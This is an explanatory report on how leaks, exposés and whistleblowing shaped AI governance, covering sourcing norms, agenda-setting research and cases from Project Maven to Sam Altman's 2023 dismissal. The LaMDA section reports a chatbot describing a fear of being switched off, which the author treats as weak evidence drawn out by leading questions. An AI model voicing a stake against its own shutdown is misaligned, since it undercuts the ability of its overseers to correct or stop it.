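# How journalistic books and insider leaks have shaped AI governance debates

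## Leaks, exposés and whistleblowing: the terms and how to judge their effect

Since about 2018, much of what outsiders know about the inner workings of AI companies has come from employees and the journalists they talk to. Their disclosures inform debates about AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and board powers that shape how companies build and release AI systems.

The disclosures take different forms. In May 2024 the news site Vox published exit paperwork that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had been giving to departing staff. The same month Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team there, resigned and posted his reasons under his own name. A year later the journalist Karen Hao published *Empire of AI*, a history of the company based largely on interviews. Anyone can check the wording of the paperwork, but it doesn't show much about who wanted those clauses or why. Leike's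 readers know who he is, what his job allowed him to see, and that he was at odds with the company's leaders. Hao's book describes motives and quarrels that no contract records, but for many of them readers have to trust the memories of unnamed sources and her judgement of those sources.

### The terms

A *leak* is internal information that someone passes to outsiders without the organisation's permission. If the organisation chooses to release the information or give it to a reporter, that is an *authorised disclosure*, even when the article credits only "a person familiar with the matter".

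An *exposé* is a published investigation that reveals what its subject had not made public. Many exposés draw on leaks, but a reporter can also produce one from court filings and persistent phone calls. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of leaking in the US government, the legal scholar David Pozen (2013) notes that angry officials often suspect an insider of leaking when a reporter has only pieced together scraps of information.

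*Whistleblowing* occurs when an insider reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. It only partly overlaps with leaking. An engineer who takes a safety complaint to her company's board is whistleblowing without leaking anything. A colleague who secretly gives a gossip site an unreleased product plan is leaking, but isn't reporting wrongdoing or danger. A whistleblower might use a *formal channel*, a reporting route set up by law or company policy, such as a regulator's office, an internal hotline or a required incident report. Whistleblower statutes protect people who use some of these routes.

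### How reporters handle unnamed sources

An *unnamed source* is a person whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish. What the reporter may do with the information depends on what the two of them agreed. AP's *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024), the rulebook of the Associated Press news agency, distinguishes four arrangements:

- On the record: the reporter may use everything and name the speaker.
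- On background: the reporter may publish the information on negotiated conditions, usually a description of the person's position in place of a name.
- On deep background: the reporter may use the information but attribute it to nobody.
- Off the record: the reporter may not publish it, though he can take it to other people and try to get it from them on the record.

Not everyone means the same thing by these phrases, so AP tells its staff to settle the terms before the interview starts.

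AP also allows reporters to use unnamed sources only for information, not opinion or speculation, that is vital to the story and unavailable any other way. The source must be reliable and in a position to have first-hand knowledge, and a manager must learn who the source is. The New York Times adopted a similar rule in 2016, requiring an editor to know the source's identity before publication, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016). AP's reporters must also explain why the source wanted anonymity and, where relevant, the source's motive. They may not write that someone declined to comment if they are already quoting that person anonymously. In a newsroom without such a rule, a company's executives may have talked even if the story says the company declined to comment.

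AP also normally wants a second source to corroborate the first, and its guide for readers, *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, adds that the sources should be independent of one another. AP accepts a single source only in rare cases, when an authoritative figure gives so much detail that nobody could doubt it. Independence is hard to establish because sources may share the same origin. Two employees who heard about a board meeting from the same director count as one source, and so do five news sites repeating one newspaper's story. AP tells its staff to try to confirm another outlet's material from unnamed sources before passing it on.

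A document can serve as a second source, within limits. If it is genuine, it proves that somebody wrote the words, but not that they are true, that it got past the draft stage or that anyone acted on it. AP requires reporters to say, as far as they can, how they got a document, and that information often helps with these doubts.

For his own research, Pozen interviewed roughly two dozen current and former officials, almost all on background, because few would say anything interesting otherwise. He used the interviews carefully, for colour and corroboration, and reported that nothing in them contradicted the public record.

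### Leaks, plants and pleaks

Pozen uses "leak" more loosely than the definition above. In his working definition, an insider gives confidential information to a journalist outside any formal process and expects to stay anonymous. This excludes a signed memoir, whose author is known, but covers disclosures whether or not anyone approved them. He then sorts leaks by approval. At one end is the *plant*, an unattributed disclosure that the president or his closest aides make or direct. At the other is the junior employee who takes documents she was never meant to see and gives them to a reporter. Most disclosures fall between the two, and Pozen calls these *pleaks*. In a pleak, a senior official talks to the press by habit and her superiors tolerate it, but nobody has cleared what she says.

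To place a disclosure on the spectrum, Pozen asks how close the speaker stands to the president, how well the disclosure serves the president's wishes, and whether the president would accept this official releasing it in this manner. The questions carry over fairly well to companies, with the chief executive in place of the president. A chief executive who has an aide pass a flattering revenue figure to a newspaper has planted it, so the disclosure is authorised. A vice-president who briefs reporters on a feud with another department is probably pleaking. Both can look identical to a real leak from the outside, which helps planters. Pozen argues that plants depend on real leaks, because if reporters received only approved material, readers would soon treat every unnamed official as a spokesman.

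He argues that the US government had prosecuted only about a dozen media leakers in 96 years because powerful people want leaks to continue. The political theorist Rahul Sagar (2013) replied that the government has been unable as well as unwilling to stop them, because of legal, technological and political constraints that are easy to underestimate. Government agencies very rarely imposed even administrative penalties on suspected leakers, although these are easier to obtain than criminal convictions, which supports Pozen's view. When a leak from a company goes unpunished, it may likewise have suited management, as Pozen's argument suggests, or management may just have been unable to find the leaker, as Sagar's suggests.

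Leakers' motives also vary. Pozen cites Stephen Hess, a scholar of Washington journalism, who found that people leak to feel important, to win a reporter's goodwill, to help or hurt a policy, to settle a grudge, to test the public's reaction, and to expose an abuse. Pozen thinks the vast majority of people who leak classified information have no interest in reporting wrongdoing. He also cites a survey from the mid-1980s in which 42% of senior officials admitted that they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak. A leaker's motive doesn't make the information false, but a grudge, for example, may affect which documents the reporter gets to see.

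### Why outsiders depend on insiders

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside researchers can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot examine unreleased versions, read the company's internal test results and incident logs, or find out who argued unsuccessfully against a launch. Companies publish some of this information voluntarily or because the law requires it, but outsiders need insiders to disclose the rest.

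That person usually has a lot to lose. A *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) forbids a person to reveal confidential information. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids criticism of the company, often after the person has left, and so can cover opinions that contain no secrets. Much of an employee's pay may be in shares of a company that is not yet publicly traded, and the employer can have a say over whether and when the employee sells them. Trade secret law adds the risk of a lawsuit. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields someone who confidentially reports a suspected crime to an official or a lawyer, but not someone who goes to a newspaper.

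Companies have good reasons for a fair amount of this secrecy. A thief who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, has taken most of what the company spent its money on. Detailed notes on how testers got a model to help with a weapon could serve as instructions. Incident files contain users' private conversations, and security flaws are safer kept unpublished until they are fixed. Staff also argue more freely over a launch if they don't expect to read their emails in the press. But one NDA can cover both the weights and an embarrassing memo, and outsiders can't tell which it is protecting.

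### From publicity to policy

A disclosure can make headlines without having an effect. Political scientists have studied the link between publicity and effect for decades, and three of their ideas help to separate the two.

The oldest of these ideas is *agenda-setting*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided on a candidate, which issues mattered most. They also measured how much attention the news media serving the town gave each issue. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) reported a correlation of +.967 between the voters' judgements and the emphasis in major news items, where +1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw concluded that coverage influences *salience*, meaning how much attention the public or lawmakers give an issue, as distinct from what they think about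 it. Later studies found weaker correlations, though McCombs put the vast majority of such comparisons at +.50 or better.

Correlations like these don't show that coverage shapes readers' concerns, since editors may be following those concerns. To test whether coverage has an effect, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, altered what people saw on the news. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch what looked like the previous evening's broadcast on four consecutive days, and spliced extra stories into some of the recordings. Thirteen viewers saw four added stories, totalling eighteen minutes, about weaknesses in American defence. These viewers ranked defence sixth among eight national problems before the experiment and second a day after the last broadcast. Its rank stayed stable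 among the fifteen viewers who saw no defence stories.

A second experiment found the same kind of shift for defence and pollution, but none for inflation, which participants had already rated 18.5 out of 20 for importance. The groups were tiny and the follow-up was short, but the experimental design can show causation, which the Chapel Hill survey could not. The inflation result suggests that publicity raises concern most when people aren't yet worried about a problem. The internal conduct of AI companies has probably been such a problem for most of the period since 2018.

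Coverage can also change which aspects of an issue people notice. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field widened from studying the salience, or prominence, of issues to include the salience of their attributes. A leak about skipped safety tests might shift the conversation about AI from jobs to testing without changing the total attention AI receives.

The second idea concerns *focusing events*. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), observed that officials often attend to a problem only after a push, such as a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland narrowed the term in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He limited it to events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or point to worse harm to come, concentrate that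 harm on a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Birkland (2018) later argued that Kingdon's version was too broad, and that events help advocates of a policy by giving them more effective arguments.

Most leaks are weak focusing events by the narrower standard. They are sudden, and officials often learn of them at the same time as the public, but many reveal a risk or a broken promise without identifiable victims. Books fit the standard even less well because publishers announce the publication date months ahead.

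Kingdon's other idea, the *policy window*, explains why even a strong push often fails to change policy. He described three separate streams: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning whether those in power have the motive and opportunity to act. A window opens when the three come together, and it may close quickly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist already. Crossley (2022), in *The opening of a policy window*, quotes a policy analyst Kingdon interviewed, who compared advocates of change to "surfers waiting for the big wave".

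### The test of effect

If the solution usually comes first, the text of a law passed soon after a leak may come from work that began years earlier. The leak may still have won the votes needed to pass it, or it may have contributed nothing. The *test of effect* therefore consists of three questions about each case: did the change follow the disclosure, did the decision-makers cite the disclosure, and does another cause explain the change equally well?

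The first question comes from the problem of direction in the agenda-setting studies. It can show that a disclosure did not affect a decision, but not that it did. The second asks whether advocates used the disclosure, as Birkland would expect. Citation is good but not conclusive evidence, because politicians like vivid examples to support what they had already decided to do, and company boards seldom admit that a newspaper influenced them. The third question comes from Kingdon's other two streams and any rival focusing event. The test works best on decisions with a clear date. It could miss the effect of a book that slowly changes how legislators' aides think about a company, even if that effect is large.

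In an invented case, a state senator introduces a bill in January that would make frontier developers publish their safety test results. In February a hospital's AI system gives dangerous advice about drug doses, and the bill clears its committee by nine votes to two. In March a newspaper prints a leaked memo in which managers at a company called Larkfield agree to skip a test they had publicly promised to run. Nine days later, Larkfield's board gives its safety team a veto over releases and doesn't mention the memo. In April the senator reads from the memo as she adds an amendment that fines companies for breaking public promises like Larkfield's. The bill becomes law in June.

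The leak deserves little credit for the law as a whole. The law came after the leak, but its main text and committee majority were already in place, and the hospital incident explains the momentum at least as well. The leak does deserve most of the credit for the amendment, which came afterwards, which the senator explicitly tied to the memo, and which nothing in the hospital story would have suggested. The board's decision is harder to judge. The leak probably prompted it, but the evidence is only that the decision followed within days and that no other cause is apparent. Minutes showing that the board had scheduled the vote in February would overturn that conclusion.

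## Google, Clearview and Facebook, 2018–2022

### Project Maven

Around the start of March 2018, someone posted on an internal Google mailing list that the company was helping the US military analyse drone footage. On 6 March the technology site Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's article on the work, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. It relied on employees who stayed anonymous because they had no permission to talk to the press.

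The work was part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in April 2017 because its drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied machine learning software to find vehicles and other objects in the footage. Vanian reported in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (2018) that a spokesperson confirmed this the same day. Google told Gizmodo that the project was a pilot on unclassified data, that people would review the images the software flagged, and that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only".

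Many employees were not reassured. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) describes their petition, which asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and to publish and enforce a policy against building warfare technology. Several thousand people signed, and nearly a dozen resigned. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. On 31 May a further leak revealed that executives expected it to grow to $250 million a year, and The Intercept (2019) later reported that they had also seen it as a way into other defence work. On the morning of 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Google declined to comment on that too, so The Intercept (2018) relied on people who knew of the announcement.

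The exposé clearly influenced Google's decision not to renew the contract. The decision came twelve weeks later, and according to Gizmodo's sources, Greene said at the meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Executives had expected to make a lot of money from the work, so it is hard to think of another explanation.

The influence of the exposé and the petition on the AI Principles that Google published on 7 June is harder to judge. *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* (AP, via CBS News) reported that the company had been working on policies of this kind for years, and a spokesperson had told Gizmodo in March that more were coming. Google would probably have published some principles anyway, but the exposé and the petition most likely explain why they came out that week and why they mentioned weapons.

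The pledge was also narrower than the petitioners wanted. Google ruled out weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It promised in the same post to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Managers had always described Maven as non-offensive, so they could have argued that it complied.

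Maven carried on without Google. According to a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, reviewed by Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, the military kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended. Another company maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. The data company Palantir became the main contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Palantir's contract ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025, and in March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven's main software platform become a permanent budgeted programme. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests since shortly after the controversy.

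Google dropped its weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making it, when it removed the whole passage on applications it would not pursue. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) documented the change from screenshots. In *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the new principles, Google executives described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, but they didn't mention that the pledge had been removed. The company had already been moving back towards defence work. According to The Next Web, it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022.

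In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". News of the negotiations leaked, and close to 600 employees, later around a thousand, signed a letter of protest, but Google went ahead. For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) asked current and former staff what had changed since 2018. They pointed to layoffs, which weaken the threat to resign, and one who had quit over Maven added that Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees used to organise. Several competitors had also signed similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by ordering its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned over the contract and explained why, under her own name,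 in interviews for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

### Project Dragonfly

Two months after Greene's announcement, a second Google project leaked. On 1 August 2018 The Intercept published details from documents marked "Google confidential" about Dragonfly, a search app for China that would remove banned websites and return no results for sensitive queries. Only about 300 of Google's 88,000 staff had known about it. The unnamed source objected to companies helping governments oppress people, and feared that the arrangement in China would become a template for other countries.

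Within days, on 3 August, six senators from both parties wrote to Pichai with a list of questions. They cited "recent news reports" as their reason for writing in the letter, which Senator Mark Warner's office released in *Warner, Colleagues Raise Concerns about Google’s Reported Plan* (2018). Pichai replied on 31 August that it was unclear whether Google would or could release a search service in China, but he did not answer their specific questions. When the reply leaked in October, The Intercept's *Google CEO Tells Senators That Censored Chinese Search Engine Could Provide* (2018) compared it with remarks at a private staff meeting, where the head of search, Ben Gomes, had given a launch target of January to April 2019. By then Vice President Mike Pence had called on Google to end Dragonfly immediately, as Fleishman reported in *White House to Google* (2018), and more than 1,400 employees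 had signed a letter demanding an independent ethics review.

An internal dispute over privacy review may have stopped the work. On 8 August The Intercept (2018) revealed that engineers were building their blacklists using search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. Google's rules required its privacy staff to review that sort of analysis, but they learned of it only from the article. They confronted the managers in charge, who then cut the engineers off from the data. Two unnamed sources described these events in The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), and said that without realistic queries the engineers could barely improve the results. Managers moved several groups of engineers to other projects.

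If that account is right, the leak worked by informing people inside Google who already had the authority to object. The account is plausible, and its claim that the engineers lost the data is specific enough that Google could easily have denied it. But Google didn't respond to requests for comment, and the account comes from two people whose independence readers can't check. It was also published by the outlet with the most to gain from a story about its own influence.

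Pichai told Congress that December that Google had no plans to launch "right now". Google first gave a firm public answer on 16 July 2019, when Karan Bhatia, a vice-president, told Senator Josh Hawley, "Yes, we have terminated that." Hawley's office published the exchange in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019).

Google ended Dragonfly after the leak, and both the senators and the privacy team acted on the reporting. But Google might have dropped the app without any publicity, because it needed Beijing's approval, and insiders had said in the original article that the US-China trade war was slowing that approval. The leak almost certainly ended the project sooner and probably made it too embarrassing to revive, but it led to no law and no public Google policy against censored search.

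### Clearview AI

In November 2019 a researcher sent Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, papers he had obtained from the Atlanta police through a public records request. They included a confidential legal memo about Clearview AI, a start-up almost nobody had heard of. Police could upload a stranger's photograph to its app and get back other pictures of the same person, with links to where each had appeared online.

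Hill's article, *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, came out on 18 January 2020. She reported that Clearview had copied more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other sites, and that, according to the company, over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its app in the past year. During her reporting, she asked police officers to run her photograph through the app. Clearview representatives then phoned the officers to ask whether they were talking to the media, so the company was evidently monitoring its police customers' searches. In February, BuzzFeed News obtained Clearview's leaked client list and found that businesses such as Macy's and Walmart had also tried the app.

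Within a week of the article, New Jersey's attorney general told the state's prosecutors to stop using Clearview. Canada's privacy commissioners, citing media reports, opened a joint investigation in February 2020 and concluded a year later that the company had conducted illegal mass surveillance. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These fines are hard to collect because Clearview has no office in the European Union and denies that EU privacy law applies to it. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine on jurisdictional grounds in 2023, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025.

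The most effective response came from Illinois, where the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 forbids companies to collect a person's faceprint without consent and lets individuals sue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the law in May 2020. In the settlement two years later, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its database, and a five-year ban on selling to anyone in Illinois, including the police. In a separate class action, a federal judge in 2025 approved a deal that gives the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, because it had too little cash to pay them.

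Of the cases from these years, Clearview offers the clearest evidence that reporting had an effect. The legal cases followed the article, the Canadian commissioners cited the coverage, and people were unlikely to sue a company they didn't know existed. The Illinois legislature also deserves much of the credit, because it had written the law twelve years earlier, without anticipating Clearview.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet, which is essentially what Clearview does. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 did not include this ban. The European Parliament named Clearview in a critical resolution that October and added the ban to its version of the Act in June 2023. Hill's book about the company, *Your Face Belongs to Us*, appeared three months later, so it could not have led to the ban or the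 ACLU settlement. The book is more useful as history. Hill reports, for example, that Google and Facebook had both built similar tools and decided not to release them, which suggests that for years the main protection against this technology was the caution of a few executives.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had fired her. A paper she had written with several co-authors, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned about large language models' energy use, the biases they absorb from unfiltered text, and people's tendency to read meaning into their fluent output. Google managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied that she would discuss a leaving date unless they met conditions such as telling her who had reviewed the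 paper. They answered that they accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

The newsletter Platformer published two internal emails the next day. In one, Gebru told a group for women at Google Brain, the research division, that the company's diversity work was pointless because nobody held its leaders to account. In the other, Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, told staff that the paper left out relevant research and had arrived a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. Dean soon posted his own email publicly. The emails show what each side said that week, but not whether managers objected to the paper's quality or to its criticism of a technology Google was selling. Outsiders couldn't see the reviews that might have answered that question. Later that month, Reuters reported some support for the second explanation: Google had introduced an extra review for papers on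 sensitive topics, and a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one such paper.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and on 9 December Pichai apologised for how Gebru's departure had led some staff to doubt their place at the company. In February 2021, after an internal inquiry, Dean announced clearer rules for reviewing papers, new procedures for sensitive departures, and diversity goals in senior managers' performance reviews. The same day, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

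The new procedures followed the publicity, and Dean tied them to Gebru's departure, so the evidence of a causal link is strong. But they did little to constrain Google, which wrote and interpreted them and could drop them without telling anyone. Members of Congress sent Pichai a letter with questions, but no law resulted. The lasting effect was probably greater attention to the issues the paper raised, because it reached a far larger audience than it would have if Google had let Gebru publish it.

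### The Facebook Files and Frances Haugen

Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on election misinformation at Facebook, planned her disclosure more carefully than any of the earlier insiders. She combined a leak with two formal channels, in roughly this order:

1. In the months before she left in May 2021, she photographed tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network, where many employees could read one another's research.
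2. She gave documents to Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal, who had first contacted her in late 2020. The Journal began publishing the Facebook Files on 13 September 2021 without naming her.
3. Her lawyers at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors.
4. On 3 October she revealed her name on the television programme 60 Minutes, and two days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee.
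5. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies of the documents. A group of news organisations obtained these and published a second wave of stories from late October.

The complaints about teenagers' mental health and political anger went to the SEC because misleading investors was plainly illegal, whereas no US law made it illegal to run a harmful ranking algorithm. Each complaint therefore compared a public statement by Facebook with internal research that seemed to contradict it. Going to the SEC also brought some legal protection against retaliation, which going to a newspaper does not. Sarah Wynn-Williams, whose memoir of Facebook appeared in 2025, also complained to the SEC.

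The documents contained a lot that reporters could quote directly. On one slide, researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Other documents showed that a programme called XCheck exempted millions of prominent users from normal rule enforcement, and that staff had warned that a 2018 change to the news feed rewarded outrage. Facebook released annotated versions of some slides and objected that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, and that some of the surveys were very small. The objection is reasonable as a point about the statistics, but less convincing as a defence of the company, which hadn't published the research and had let few outsiders do better studies.

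On 27 September Facebook paused its plan for an Instagram for children under 13. The Journal's articles surely affected the timing, but 44 attorneys general had already asked the company that May to abandon it. The SEC had announced no enforcement action on Haugen's complaints by the end of 2024.

Congress considered many bills but enacted none. Nine days after Haugen's testimony, senior House Democrats announced the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, which would have removed some of the platforms' immunity from lawsuits over harmful recommendations. It never left committee. Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired her Senate hearing, and Marsha Blackburn, the subcommittee's senior Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022 and cited the hearings as their reason. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but the House let it expire, and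 the two senators reintroduced it in May 2025. Haugen had brought these bills public attention, sympathetic victims and support from both parties, but objections about free speech, heavy lobbying and the House leadership stopped them.

In Europe, laws did follow, and some politicians gave Haugen credit for them. She addressed a committee of the European Parliament in November 2021 while it was considering the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, submit to audits and give researchers access to data. These main provisions were already in the Commission's proposal of December 2020, before she had handed over any documents, so she can't have inspired them. Her evidence may still have helped the Parliament resist pressure to weaken the text.

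Her clearest effect in the United States came through state attorneys general. In November 2021 a group of them announced an investigation of Instagram, citing the reports of internal research at Meta, as Facebook had renamed itself the month before. In October 2023 more than 30 states jointly sued Meta, largely under existing consumer protection laws.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for hate speech and discrimination. He came to believe that it was sentient. He took this claim to his managers in April 2022, and they rejected it. Google put him on leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. On 11 June the Washington Post published his story, and he posted a long conversation with LaMDA online. LaMDA's replies included descriptions of loneliness and a fear of being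 switched off. Google fired him in July, saying that LaMDA had been through eleven reviews and calling his claims "wholly unfounded".

The transcript was weaker evidence of sentience than it looked. Lemoine had assembled it from several sessions and edited his own prompts for readability. He had also asked leading questions, including one that assumed LaMDA wanted people at Google to know it was sentient. A model trained on human writing would probably go along with such questions whether or not it felt anything. The transcript did show the public how fluent Google's private models had become, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

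Lemoine's story received worldwide coverage, but no legislature passed a law because of it, and Google announced no change of policy. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but the Commission had proposed that rule fourteen months before the story came out. Most AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong, so officials had no agreed problem to solve, and even those who took him seriously had no measure ready that would have settled the question. Gebru and Mitchell wrote in the Post that they had warned Google that people would see a mind behind fluent text. Their narrower point would have been a better basis for policy, but it got much less attention.

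### Why some changes lasted

Public attention was a poor predictor of which outcomes lasted. Lemoine and Haugen became famous around the world within days, but Hill's article about Clearview, a company that most people still couldn't name, led to the firmest restrictions of the period. Those restrictions seem to have lasted because outsiders could enforce them. Anyone whose face was in Clearview's database could sue in Illinois, and the company can't cancel its settlement because the market has changed. How long each restriction lasts still depends on the settlement's text, which set a five-year limit on the ban on sales to the Illinois police.

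Google's weapons pledge had no such outsider to enforce it. The employees who had won it could enforce it only by threatening to leave or to embarrass the company, and both threats had lost much of their force by 2025. Google easily deleted the pledge, avoiding the awkwardness of breaking it while it was in place.

Whether a law already existed also mattered a great deal. The cases against Clearview and the state cases against Meta relied on old statutes, and the Digital Services Act had already been drafted when Haugen arrived in Brussels. Congress would have had to write a new law, and in almost three years her evidence led to a bill passing only one chamber. This fits Kingdon's view that a solution usually has to be ready before a policy window opens. Six famous cases can't prove that view, and Dragonfly is an exception, because Google hasn't restarted the project even though no law or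 pledge prevents it. Beijing's unwillingness to let Google back into China may have had as much to do with that as any leak.

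## The dismissal of Sam Altman and its retellings, 2023–2026

Unlike the Google employees who won the weapons pledge, OpenAI's directors had formal power over their company, and on 17 November 2023 they used it to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four days later OpenAI agreed to take him back. The directors said very little about their reasons, so for months the public relied mainly on unnamed sources. Sworn testimony and original documents came out in 2025 and 2026, largely because of a lawsuit about a different matter, and allow an unusually good check on the earlier reporting.

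### The nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all humanity. Research on that scale cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could take investment. Microsoft invested $13 billion over the next four years, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The nonprofit's board still governed all of OpenAI, including the for-profit arm. Most of the board's members were independent, and the independent directors held no shares, as OpenAI (2023) said in its statement announcing Altman's departure.

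Shareholders can usually replace a company's directors, but a nonprofit has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, explained to the jury in 2026 how this affects the board's role. He said a nonprofit board doesn't manage the organisation, but choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important jobs, and it may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. OpenAI's directors therefore didn't have to prove misconduct to dismiss Altman, but they did have to know what was going on, and they depended heavily on him for that information. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, made this point in her testimony, which Piedmont Exedra reported alongside Schizer's.

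By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman sat on it with Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired it, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Several directors had left earlier in the year, so Sutskever and the three independent directors could now outvote Altman and Brockman.

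### The memos and the dismissal

Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year but considered it unfeasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. He said so under oath on 1 October 2025, in testimony partly available as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. After the board shrank, he discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

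Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman. He sent both memos by disappearing email because he worried they would leak, and he kept the discussions from Altman, who he thought "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wanted Altman to be fired.

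Sutskever blew the whistle without involving journalists, by taking his complaint about Altman to fellow board members who had the authority to act on it. They dismissed Altman, but then had difficulty justifying the decision to everyone else.

The board announced on Friday 17 November that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. When the Associated Press (2023) asked what Altman had been less than candid about, a spokesperson didn't immediately respond. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day.

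On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. More than 700 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft if Altman didn't return. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

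### Whether silence reversed the decision

Some people who followed the dismissal think the directors lost because they wouldn't explain themselves, and there is good evidence that their silence hurt them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's later account, Murati and other executives told the board at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. People familiar with the situation said at the time that even Shear, whom the board had just hired, couldn't get its detailed reasons in writing. Employees heard a single sentence from the board, while Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning them to say there had been "an evil coup". McCauley testified that she and other directors heard about these calls.

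But the two people who knew the evidence best changed sides. Sutskever had written the memos, yet he signed the letter. He testified at the 2026 trial that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, but she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*).

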